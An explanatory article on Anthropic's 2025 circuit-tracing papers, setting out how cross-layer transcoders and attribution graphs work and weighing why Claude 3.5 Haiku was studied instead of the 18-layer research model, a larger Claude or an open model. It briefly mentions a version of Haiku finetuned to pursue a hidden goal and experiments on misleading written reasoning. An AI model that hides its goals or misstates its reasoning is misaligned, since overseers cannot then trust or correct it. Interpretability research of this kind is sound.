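# Why Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku rather than in a larger or an open model

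## How circuit tracing works and which models it was used on

Circuit tracing is a method for following the intermediate steps by which a language model turns a prompt into an output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the technique and tests it mostly on a small research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model for customers, in ten case studies that range from rhyming couplets to the refusal of harmful requests.

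Anthropic had larger models than Haiku, and there were also open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. The team's reasons for choosing Haiku matter beyond the two papers because some people think researchers can do important safety work only on frontier models (those at or near the leading edge of capability), and so only inside or alongside the companies that build them. Judging the possible reasons requires some knowledge of the method, which determines the resources needed to study each model and what researchers can learn from it.

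### The two models

Anthropic has never released the research model, which is called 18L after its 18 layers. It was only pretrained, meaning it learned to predict the next piece of text across a large, general collection of writing. Haiku, like other commercial models, was also finetuned, a later round of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines to answer some of them.

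Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Haiku on 22 October 2024 as the next generation of its fastest model, and said it matched Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the previous generation, on many evaluations (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Customers got access on 4 November (Willison, *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Its weights are not public. Both circuit-tracing papers call it a frontier model, which is true only in a loose sense, because it ranked 14th of 80 tracked models at its release in the database kept by the research group Epoch AI (*Claude 3.5 Haiku*).

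### From neurons to features

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and they produce one new token at a time. At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer adds to. Attention layers move information from one position to another, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information within a single position using many simple units called neurons.

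Studying a language model by looking at what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a typical neuron is active in many unrelated situations. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Researchers get around this by training a second network, whose units they call features, to stand in for part of the first. Training pushes the features to be sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one token. As a result, many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular word, the state of Texas, or the fact that the name of a capital city is about to follow. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks down a model's activations at one point. A transcoder imitates a computation by predicting an MLP layer's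 output from its input, which lets researchers work out how one feature acts on another.

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In symbols, with $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features there are

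$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

and the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The transcoder learns the matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, which keeps most features inactive. Training minimises both the gap between the estimate and the real MLP output and a penalty on feature activity. Two measures of a transcoder's quality are reconstruction error, the share of the MLP outputs it fails to reproduce, and L0, the average number of features active on one token. A lower L0 gives simpler pictures. The team trained transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for 18L, and up to 30 million for Haiku.

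Letting features reach across layers shortens the chains that a person has to follow. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path of seven successive features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" step by step, the shorter account is wrong about how the model works.

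### From features to a graph

A replacement model runs like the original model, except that at each MLP layer the summed output of the transcoder's features replaces the neurons' output. On its own, it is only a rough match for the original, because small errors at one layer feed into the next and grow. With the largest transcoder for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched 18L's in half of a varied set of test cases, which excluded the easy tokens that 18L predicted with high confidence.

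To study a particular prompt, the researchers patch the replacement model. They add error nodes, which correct whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position. They also run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and some scaling factors, and hold these fixed in the patched model. The patched model matches the original's output exactly, but only on this prompt, and the two may still reach that output in different ways. The error nodes have no interpretation, but they show how much of the computation remains unexplained.

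Freezing the attention patterns has a mathematical purpose. It removes the remaining nonlinear steps between features, so that one feature's direct effect on another becomes a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target on this prompt. The total input to any feature is then just the sum of the effects arriving at it. Drawn out, these effects form an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens, and its edges show which of them influenced which others and how strongly.

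Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so pruning comes next. The researchers score each node by its influence on the output along every path through the graph, direct or roundabout. If $A$ now stands for the table of all edge strengths, made positive and scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, the total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where the first term counts direct effects, the second effects through one intermediary, and so on. Discarding the weakest nodes typically cuts their number about tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. People do the rest by hand. They look at the texts on which each surviving feature is most active, give it a label, and gather features with similar roles into groups that the papers call supernodes.

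The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test its claims by intervening on the original model. They suppress a group of features, often by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some agreement is expected because the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the set-up. Effects further along are more informative, especially those on the words the model produces. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

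### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku continues it with "Austin", with a probability of 98%. A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in training.

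The graph contains the two steps. Features for Dallas activate a group of features about Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capital cities in general. Some of these "capital" features respond to the same idea in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The Texas group and the capital-naming group then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features that promote that one word. The graph also contains a shortcut, an edge that runs from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

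Suppressing features in Haiku itself confirmed the main paths in the traced circuit. Suppressing the Dallas group of features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group led it to give continuations that were not capitals.

In a more striking test, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, although the prompt still said Dallas. Georgia features, taken from a prompt about Savannah, produced "Atlanta". Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced Victoria, Beijing and Constantinople, but they had to be activated much more strongly, perhaps because the circuit fits American states better than provinces, countries or empires. These results are hard to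 explain by a stored sentence about Dallas. Part of the model represents "the state in question", and the answer changes when another state or territory is represented there.

### Where the method falls short

The Dallas example is one of the successful cases, and the papers acknowledge that they chose their published examples from such cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of prompts, though they warn that the figure is hard to pin down. Even in the published examples, the diagrams cover a small fraction of what the model did. They offer the examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a given context but leave open how common it is. For instance, they found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may have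 had no feature for the planned word.

One large class of failures comes from freezing attention. The graphs trace the information that attention carries between positions in the text, but they don't show why attention went to those positions. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention picks out that word because the word before it was "Aunt", a mechanism researchers already understood in much simpler models. Similarly, when Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that a feature marks option B as correct, but not how 1945 came to have that mark. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.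 Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a way to explain attention patterns through features, so this is a limit of the March 2025 work more than of the whole approach.

Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the origin of the refusal. Reading a graph is slow as well. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words.

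### A new transcoder for every model

A transcoder works only with the model it was trained for. Its encoder takes in that model's residual stream, and its decoder predicts that model's MLP outputs. Another model will differ in its number of layers, the width of its residual stream and where it represents each concept, so only the know-how from training 18L's transcoders carries over to Haiku. The training data also has to suit the model. The team used only pretraining data for 18L's transcoders and a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data for Haiku's.

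Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate transcoder, with 10 million features, even for a finetuned version of Haiku. Other researchers had finetuned this version to pursue a hidden goal, and it is the subject of one of the ten case studies. The original transcoder might have worked, since a finetuned model shares much with its parent, but the team evidently thought careful work required a new one.

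Outside groups have met the same requirement. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained cross-layer transcoders with 589,824 features for a 12-layer model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take images as well as text, using a transcoder for each layer. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) published *circuit-tracer*, a software library that automates much of the work of finding and testing circuits.

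Training the cross-layer transcoder takes the most compute, and larger models require more. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as up-front work that benefits many later uses: once a transcoder exists, each further prompt needs only a new graph and someone to read it. They also point out that a team could instead build graphs from per-layer transcoders or, with no extra training, from raw neurons. These graphs are still informative, but they are longer and harder to read. For the kind of graph in the Dallas example, Anthropic had to choose a model and train its transcoder before it could know which of the model's behaviours the graphs would explain. Switching to another model would have meant training another transcoder.

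## What the authors said about the choice and what must be inferred

The running text and footnotes of the two papers contain no argument for studying Haiku rather than another model. The team had good reason to choose carefully, though, because each model needs its own transcoder.

### What the papers, the announcement and an interview contain

Lindsey and colleagues introduce Haiku as Anthropic's "lightweight production model". They note that other researchers had already explored many of the behaviours they study, and that their own methods add insight "in the context of a frontier model". That phrase is the closest they come to justifying the choice of Haiku, and they don't develop it. A reader could infer low cost from "lightweight" and high capability from "frontier", but the authors offer neither as a reason. Their open questions include how the same mechanisms appear in other models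 and how they change with scale, so they treat Haiku as one case.

Ameisen and colleagues discuss at some length how much computing transcoders require. They estimate the amount needed to train them for two open-weight models in Google's Gemma 2 family, to give other groups a rough idea. They don't connect these requirements with the choice of Haiku, or say whether they considered tracing Gemma themselves.

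Ameisen and colleagues do give a reason for using Haiku in one experiment. For the sum 36+59, they switch from 18L to Haiku "because the patterns are clearer". The graph for this sum has several parallel paths. Some estimate the rough size of the answer. Another works out its last digit, using features that behave like entries in an addition table (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5). Together they produce 95. The team found similar but less precise families of features in 18L. 18L also got slightly fewer of these sums right, 98.6% against Haiku's 100%, and did much better when the prompt began with "calc:", a prefix Haiku didn't need. But this reason explains only why the team, which had transcoders for both models, chose Haiku for one illustration, a much smaller decision than choosing a subject for ten case studies.

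Anthropic's summary for general readers gives no reason for the choice either. It mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, can reason in writing at length before it answers, and that such reasoning is sometimes misleading, but the experiments on misleading reasoning used Haiku. Elsewhere Anthropic acknowledges that the method must improve before it can handle the thousands of words that newer models write while reasoning. That limit concerns the length of the text, so it would not have ruled out studying Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short prompts.

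Josh Batson, the corresponding author of both papers, discussed the work in June 2025 in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem? Two of Batson's remarks concern capability and cost. The first came in a story about rhyming couplets. Batson had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of a line, and was surprised to find that it planned ahead. Batson wondered aloud whether the mistake came from underestimating this model: "It's not like our smartest model." Batson was explaining a wrong prediction, so the remark confirms that the team knew it was studying one of Anthropic's less capable models, but doesn't explain why it did so.

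Batson's other remark, about an earlier project on Claude 3 Sonnet, was that pulling more features out of a model costs more and that 30 million had been enough to see a lot. That project produced a version of the model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in every conversation. Later in the interview, Batson predicted that the team's future targets would be harder to study, but that more capable models would help. This fits a plan to start with Haiku and move on to stronger models, though Batson did not describe the choice in those terms.

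### The precedent of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic had explained more of its reasoning ten months before the circuit-tracing papers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes why the interpretability team wanted to study a large model. The team had previously shown that a sparse autoencoder could find meaningful features in a one-layer transformer. A major concern was that the method would fail on state-of-the-art models, either because the engineering became impractical or because large models work differently, and so would be of no practical use for AI safety. To find out, the team tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, using the same version that customers were using.

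The method worked well enough to settle the concern about feasibility. The largest of three autoencoders had about 34 million features, including some for famous landmarks, errors in code, deception and flattery. Raising or lowering a feature's activity changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the feature's apparent meaning.

The same reasoning applies to circuit tracing, since a method shown to work only on an unreleased research model may not work on the models people use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Lindsey and others had earlier tested crosscoders, dictionaries of features that span several layers, on an 18-layer model. One variant achieved a lower loss (the quantity that training minimises) than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. The group's standard practice seems to be to try a new tool on a small model and then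 apply it to a commercial one. Still, the stated reason was for the 2024 project, and applying it to Haiku is an inference.

It is also a reason to study a large model, but not a reason to choose any particular one. Sonnet was the middle model of its generation. Willison placed it between "the inexpensive Haiku and the GPT-4-class Opus" in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post named after the paper. Templeton and colleagues don't compare Sonnet with Haiku or Opus as a subject of study where they set out their motivation and experiments. They did have access to Opus, which they used to grade how well features matched their descriptions.

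Circuit tracing is a much bigger job than finding features at one layer, which may explain why Anthropic went from a mid-sized model in 2024 to a lightweight one in 2025. Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream at a single point, halfway through the model. They expected to find abstract features there, and training took less compute because the residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer. An autoencoder with $F$ features on a residual stream of width $d$ needs about $2Fd$ parameters, half to read from the stream and half to write its reconstruction.

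A cross-layer transcoder with the same total number of features, divided equally among $L$ layers, also needs $Fd$ parameters for reading. Writing takes many more. A feature in the first layer needs a separate set of output weights for every layer, a feature in the last layer needs only one set, and the average is $(L+1)/2$. The total is therefore about

$$Fd\left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

The transcoder for 18L covers 17 layers, because the model's first layer has no MLP. With $L = 17$, it has $10Fd$ parameters, five times as many as an autoencoder with the same number of features. Training also requires recording the model's activations at every layer. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this takes no more computation than recording one layer, but it multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers.

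Tracing circuits also requires a more complete set of features than studying features individually. The autoencoders for Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity at the chosen point, which was enough to find individual features and test what they did. In a circuit, one missing feature can stop researchers from following the chain further back. And while Sonnet's 34 million features all described a single point in the model, the 30 million in Haiku's largest transcoder had to cover every layer. So the fact that Anthropic found features in Sonnet in 2024 doesn't mean it could have traced Sonnet's circuits just as easily in 2025.

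The 2024 paper also suggests an innocent reason why the later work didn't explain the choice of Haiku. Templeton and colleagues write that Sonnet is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons, so they withheld its size and left the units off some plots. If the team chose Haiku partly because its small size kept costs manageable, a full explanation would have required the kind of figures Anthropic prefers to keep private. The team may also have thought the choice didn't need defending.

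### Telling stated reasons from inferred ones

In the available record, the only reason the authors or Anthropic gave for using Haiku is that its addition features were clearer than 18L's. Any fuller explanation has to be inferred from facts about the models or the method that would have made Haiku a sensible choice and that the team was in a position to know.

Even without a quotation from the authors, we can confidently infer that they cared about the cost of training a transcoder. But a fact can have motivated the choice of Haiku only if the team knew or expected it beforehand. Planning in poems, now one of the best-known findings about Haiku, doesn't meet this condition. According to Anthropic's post, the researchers had set out to show that the model did *not* plan ahead, so the finding may justify the choice in hindsight but can't have motivated it. Haiku's refusals could have been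 a motive, because the team knew in advance that it would find them there.

Other inferences are possible but weakly supported. In their acknowledgments, Lindsey and colleagues credit others at Anthropic with building the version of Haiku that has a hidden goal and with training sparse autoencoders on it. So other people at the company were evidently using Haiku for safety experiments. A familiar model with existing tools is easier to work on, and that may well have influenced the decision. But the acknowledgments don't show whether this work came before the decision to trace Haiku.

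### Three alternatives to Haiku

The choice of Haiku raises three questions, because the team could instead have stayed with 18L alone, traced a larger Claude model, or traced an open-weight model. A reason for choosing Haiku counts against one of these alternatives only if it shows that the alternative was clearly worse for this project, though not necessarily impossible.

The addition experiment shows why the choice of Haiku over 18L has to be explained separately from the choice of Haiku over a larger Claude. Haiku's clearer features are a good reason to prefer it to 18L, but not to a larger Claude, which would presumably add at least as well. If anything, they favour the larger model. Ameisen and colleagues observe that Haiku's features often represent richer abstractions than 18L's, in line with its greater capabilities, and if that trend continues, a larger Claude would have been an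 even more rewarding subject. Avoiding unnecessary expense could justify choosing Haiku, since it already got every sum right and a larger model could not have improved on that, but this is a separate reason that needs its own evidence.

Clear addition features don't rule out an open-weight model either. Ameisen and colleagues note that their results broadly agree with Nikankin and colleagues' earlier finding that language models add by combining many rules of thumb. Any open model that reliably added two-digit numbers might have shown the same structure just as clearly. To prefer Haiku on these grounds, the team would have needed evidence that the available open models were worse at addition or harder to interpret, and the paper includes no such comparison.

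The one reason the authors gave in writing counts against 18L, but not against a larger Claude or an open model. The lack of safety training also counts against 18L, whereas larger Claude models and many open-weight models had plenty of it. The cost of a transcoder counts against a larger Claude, but it would have favoured staying with 18L and does not rule out an open model of modest size.

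## What Claude 3.5 Haiku offered that the 18-layer model did not

The easiest alternative was to write both papers about 18L, the model on which the team had developed the method. Haiku was clearly more capable, but there is little published evidence that 18L's limits hindered the research. Neither paper describes a behaviour that the team looked for in 18L and failed to find. The only direct comparisons are one experiment on arithmetic, one on translated paragraphs, and a remark about how rich the features looked.

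### What 18L could already do

Ameisen and colleagues take two of their main worked examples from 18L. In one, the model completes the made-up acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name, and each path promotes that word's first letter in the right position. In the other, 18L gives "basketball" a 65% probability as the next word in "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and another from Jordan's name to features about basketball. Suppressing the start of either path made "basketball" much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other path, so the two seem to work in parallel.

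Lindsey and colleagues found the same pair of paths in Haiku when they asked it about Jordan's sport. So they would have learned much the same about simple recall from the small model. While developing the method, the team also used number sequences, a line of Python and a few sentences in French as prompts.

In one of Haiku's harder case studies, the prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asks which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku suggests visual disturbances. Its graph contains features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never names, and these features promote the symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead. A small model trained only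 to predict text might well fail at this, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report testing one.

### Adding two-digit numbers

Addition gives the most exact comparison because the researchers could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, using 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=". 18L got 98.6% of them right, which is about 140 mistakes, while Haiku made none. Ameisen and colleagues also plotted the activity of each feature that was active at the equals sign over the whole grid of sums. A feature for "the second number ends in 9" appears as stripes, and a feature for "the sum is around 92" as a diagonal band. On this narrow task the plots describe a feature completely, so researchers don't have to guess its meaning from examples of text.

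Ameisen and colleagues suggest that 18L may make mistakes because its features are less precise. They don't test this, for example by checking whether the wrong answers fall where the plots are blurriest.

Some of the similarity between the two models' features would have appeared whatever they had learned. Both contain the addition-table entries, which the team calls "lookup table" features. A feature's input, before the threshold decides whether it is active, is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Writing that input as $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b) + c$, it follows that

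$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A single feature can't recognise every pair that adds up to 5 without also responding to some wrong pairs. It adds a contribution from each number and activates when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same sum as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4, so if both correct pairs exceed the threshold, at least one wrong pair does too. A model therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum, and lookup-table features provide it. Because this constraint comes from the architecture of the models and their transcoders, finding such features in both 18L and Haiku is weak evidence that they learned arithmetic in the same way.

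In Haiku, the team also found one of these features, for 6+9, active outside arithmetic problems, in a table of astronomical observations, a spreadsheet of costs, and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. Haiku predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for 9+9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

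Lindsey and colleagues call this reuse an abstraction that "appears to have emerged with model scale". The swap is good evidence of reuse in Haiku, but it is no evidence about scale, because they don't report looking for the same reuse in the 18-layer model.

### Features shared between languages

The other experiment asks how far each model represents the meaning of a text in the same way whatever language it is in. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active in two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

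$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They calculated this separately for every layer and every pair of languages. As a baseline, they did the same with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active in almost any text.

Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while many more of those in the middle layers were shared across languages. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues don't name the smaller model in their text, but it is evidently 18L, the only smaller model for which the two papers describe transcoders.

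The difference between the transcoders could have distorted this result. Larger transcoders tend to have narrower features. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all of them, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. Narrower features should make it harder for two languages to activate the same one. If the team used its largest transcoder for each model, this would have reduced the sharing measured in Haiku, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

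The mix of languages in the transcoders' training text could bias the comparison between the two models in either direction. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own multilingual models and transcoders. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), they argue that comparing languages fairly requires transcoders trained on a balanced mixture, because otherwise the features favour the dominant language. Neither Anthropic paper gives the mixture used to train the transcoders for 18L or Haiku.

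Overlap also shows only that the same features are active, not that they do the same job in each language. For Haiku, there is evidence that some do. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" that they had found using an English prompt. Haiku then produced a synonym in the language of the prompt, although the replacement features had to be about four times as active as normal. The papers report no such test on 18L. So we know that some of Haiku's features do the same job in different languages, and that 18L has less overlap, but not whether 18L's shared features work any less well.

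### Whether scale explains the difference

Two models can't establish that shared circuitry increases with model scale, as Anthropic's summary states, especially when they differ in more than size. Haiku is larger, but it was also finetuned, which the 18-layer model wasn't, and it may have been trained on a different amount of text and a different mix of languages. Its transcoder was also larger and trained on different data. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap in overlap, and most could also have contributed to the gap between the models on addition.

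Outside research suggests that size alone is a poor explanation. Harrasse and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on five languages, varying the proportion of English from 20% to 90%, and measured how evenly each feature was active across the languages. In every mixture, the most widely shared features were in the middle layers, as they were in Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model from Meta. A 4-layer model did not show this pattern, so there may be a minimum size, but that model was also trained only on simple children's stories. An 18-layer model should be well above any such minimum.

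The amount of training matters too. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows an open model, BLOOM-1B, through pretraining and finds that its most important features overlap more and more across languages, even though the model's size stays the same. If Haiku trained on more text than 18L, as one would expect of a commercial product, the extra training alone could explain part of its advantage.

The closest thing to a controlled test of size is *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026), which applied one sparse autoencoder recipe to five open models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model solved school mathematics problems in six languages, and the researchers counted how many of the 128 features active at a time were the same in two languages. In Gemma-3-4B, 87–96% were the same, compared with only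 4–6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two models from the same family, the share rose almost identically, from 11–15% to 50–62% in deeper layers, although the second model is more than twice the size of the first.

Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture matters more than scale, but their four model families also differ in training data, so architecture is only one possible explanation. Their models range from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which is too narrow to rule out an effect of size over a wider range. They also kept only problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left 60 for Llama and 202 for the larger Qwen. Still, the gap of about 90% to 5% between models of similar size is far bigger than the twofold gap between Haiku and 18L, so differences other than size could easily have produced the result that Anthropic attributes to scale.

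Capability is a somewhat better explanation. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that later generations of a model series use a larger proportion of shared neurons, and that this proportion rises with scores on multilingual tests, generally even across model families. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suggest that general representations are "linked to model capabilities". But this is a correlation, and better training could produce both the higher scores and the sharing.

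How much sharing researchers find also depends on the task they test. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that models use to make a verb agree with its subject. They compared 29 languages and found that models used similar heads for the languages that change the verb's ending. The heads used for languages that don't, such as Chinese, had much less in common with these. English fell in between, and was closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs do take an ending. Paragraphs in three languages are a small sample of what a model might share across languages.

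Haiku is still a better choice than 18L for studying abstract, multilingual features because it has more of them, whatever the cause. But the cause matters when extending the comparison to other models. If size were responsible, a larger Claude should have been better still, whereas if it were training, a well-trained small model from another company might have worked just as well.

When the team chose Haiku, it could expect a commercial model to be more capable than 18L, and this plausibly motivated the choice. The overlap result and the impression that Haiku's features are often richer both came from the project, and the papers don't indicate that anyone had either beforehand. Ameisen and colleagues don't score richness, but they show 50 randomly chosen features from each model so that readers can check the impression for themselves. Planning may be another advantage of the larger model,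 judging by the title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

### What the team measured on 18L

The team used 18L to test whether the method worked well. It trained cross-layer transcoders of several sizes and compared them with per-layer transcoders it had also trained, using 18L's raw neurons as a baseline. The test prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding books. The researchers set the cut-off for easy tokens at 80% confidence and used 260 of the passages to score the graphs.

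The 50% match between the replacement model's next token and 18L's own is the harshest of the tests, because one bad error anywhere in the computation can change the answer. Two gentler scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much consists of error nodes. The completeness score takes the inputs to each node and asks what share comes from something other than an error node, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score follows influence all the way back to its origin. Nothing in the graph feeds into a prompt token or an error node, so all influence on the output must start at one or the other. With $B$ for the table of total influence described earlier, the replacement score is the part that starts at the tokens:

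$$R = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{\text{output},\,e}$$

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and the graph from per-layer transcoders has 0.78, so the two are almost equal on individual steps. They differ much more on whole explanations, with replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

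Path length accounts for much of that, because errors can enter at each step. Path length is the average number of steps from a prompt token to the output, with stronger paths counting for more. On the Copenhagen analogy, it was 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 60% survives 2.3 steps, and if 78% survives each step, about 40% survives 3.7. This rough arithmetic combines figures from two prompts, but the results are close to the reported scores.

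The team also used these scores to decide how heavily to prune. For another acronym prompt, a light setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) later used both measures in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* to check graphs in which each feature describes a whole turn of a conversation rather than one token.

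A graph can score well on all of these measures and still describe the wrong mechanism, so the researchers also tested how the models responded to disturbances. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature individually and measured how much the output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and much better than how active it was. This supports the decision to count indirect paths when pruning.

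A broader test compared the patched replacement model with 18L itself. The researchers made the same small change inside both, such as altering one feature or shifting the residual stream in a random direction, and compared the effects in later layers. After just one layer, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, the effects diverged gradually in direction, but the errors in their size could be very large, and were worse with larger transcoders than with smaller ones.

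### A less complete view of Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues also report how well the largest transcoder for each model fits.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tokens used in training | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 (features active per token) | 88 | 235 |

Letting more features be active normally reduces a transcoder's error but makes its graphs messier. Haiku was the more interesting model, but its transcoder did worse than the 18-layer model's on both measures. It had three times as many features and was trained on over five times as much text, yet it left almost twice the error and produced graphs with more than twice as many active features per token.

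The most likely reason is that Haiku represents more concepts, so even 30 million features cover a smaller share of them. The training settings also differed. The team used the same penalty on feature activity for every size of transcoder for 18L, but had to raise it as the transcoders grew for Haiku because L0 otherwise went up. For Haiku, both error and L0 were still falling at the largest size, which suggests that a larger transcoder would have fitted better.

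The two error figures are not perfectly comparable, because each is relative to that model's own MLP outputs, and the same error may affect the final answer more in one model than in the other. Still, the gap is wide enough to be hard to dismiss. The team gave up some clarity by choosing Haiku for the case studies, since 18L would have produced cleaner graphs, though of simpler behaviour.

### How far the checks on 18L apply to Haiku

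Lindsey and colleagues refer readers to the companion paper for a more systematic evaluation of the method, and most of that evaluation concerns the 18-layer model. Its main practical conclusion is that cross-layer transcoders give shorter and more complete graphs than per-layer ones. This probably holds for Haiku too, because the advantage comes from merging repeated steps across layers, and there is no obvious reason for that to stop working in a more capable model.

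The text of the two papers gives no completeness or replacement score for Haiku. Its transcoder fits less well than 18L's, so its scores would probably be lower. Small losses compound along a path. If the share of influence that survives each step fell from 80% to 70%, the share that survives 2.3 steps would fall from about 60% to 44%. The result on larger transcoders is another reason for caution, because Haiku's has three times as many features as the largest one tested on 18L. The 260 test prompts were also ordinary passages of text, whereas many of Haiku's case studies are requests to an assistant, a format that 18L never learned in finetuning.

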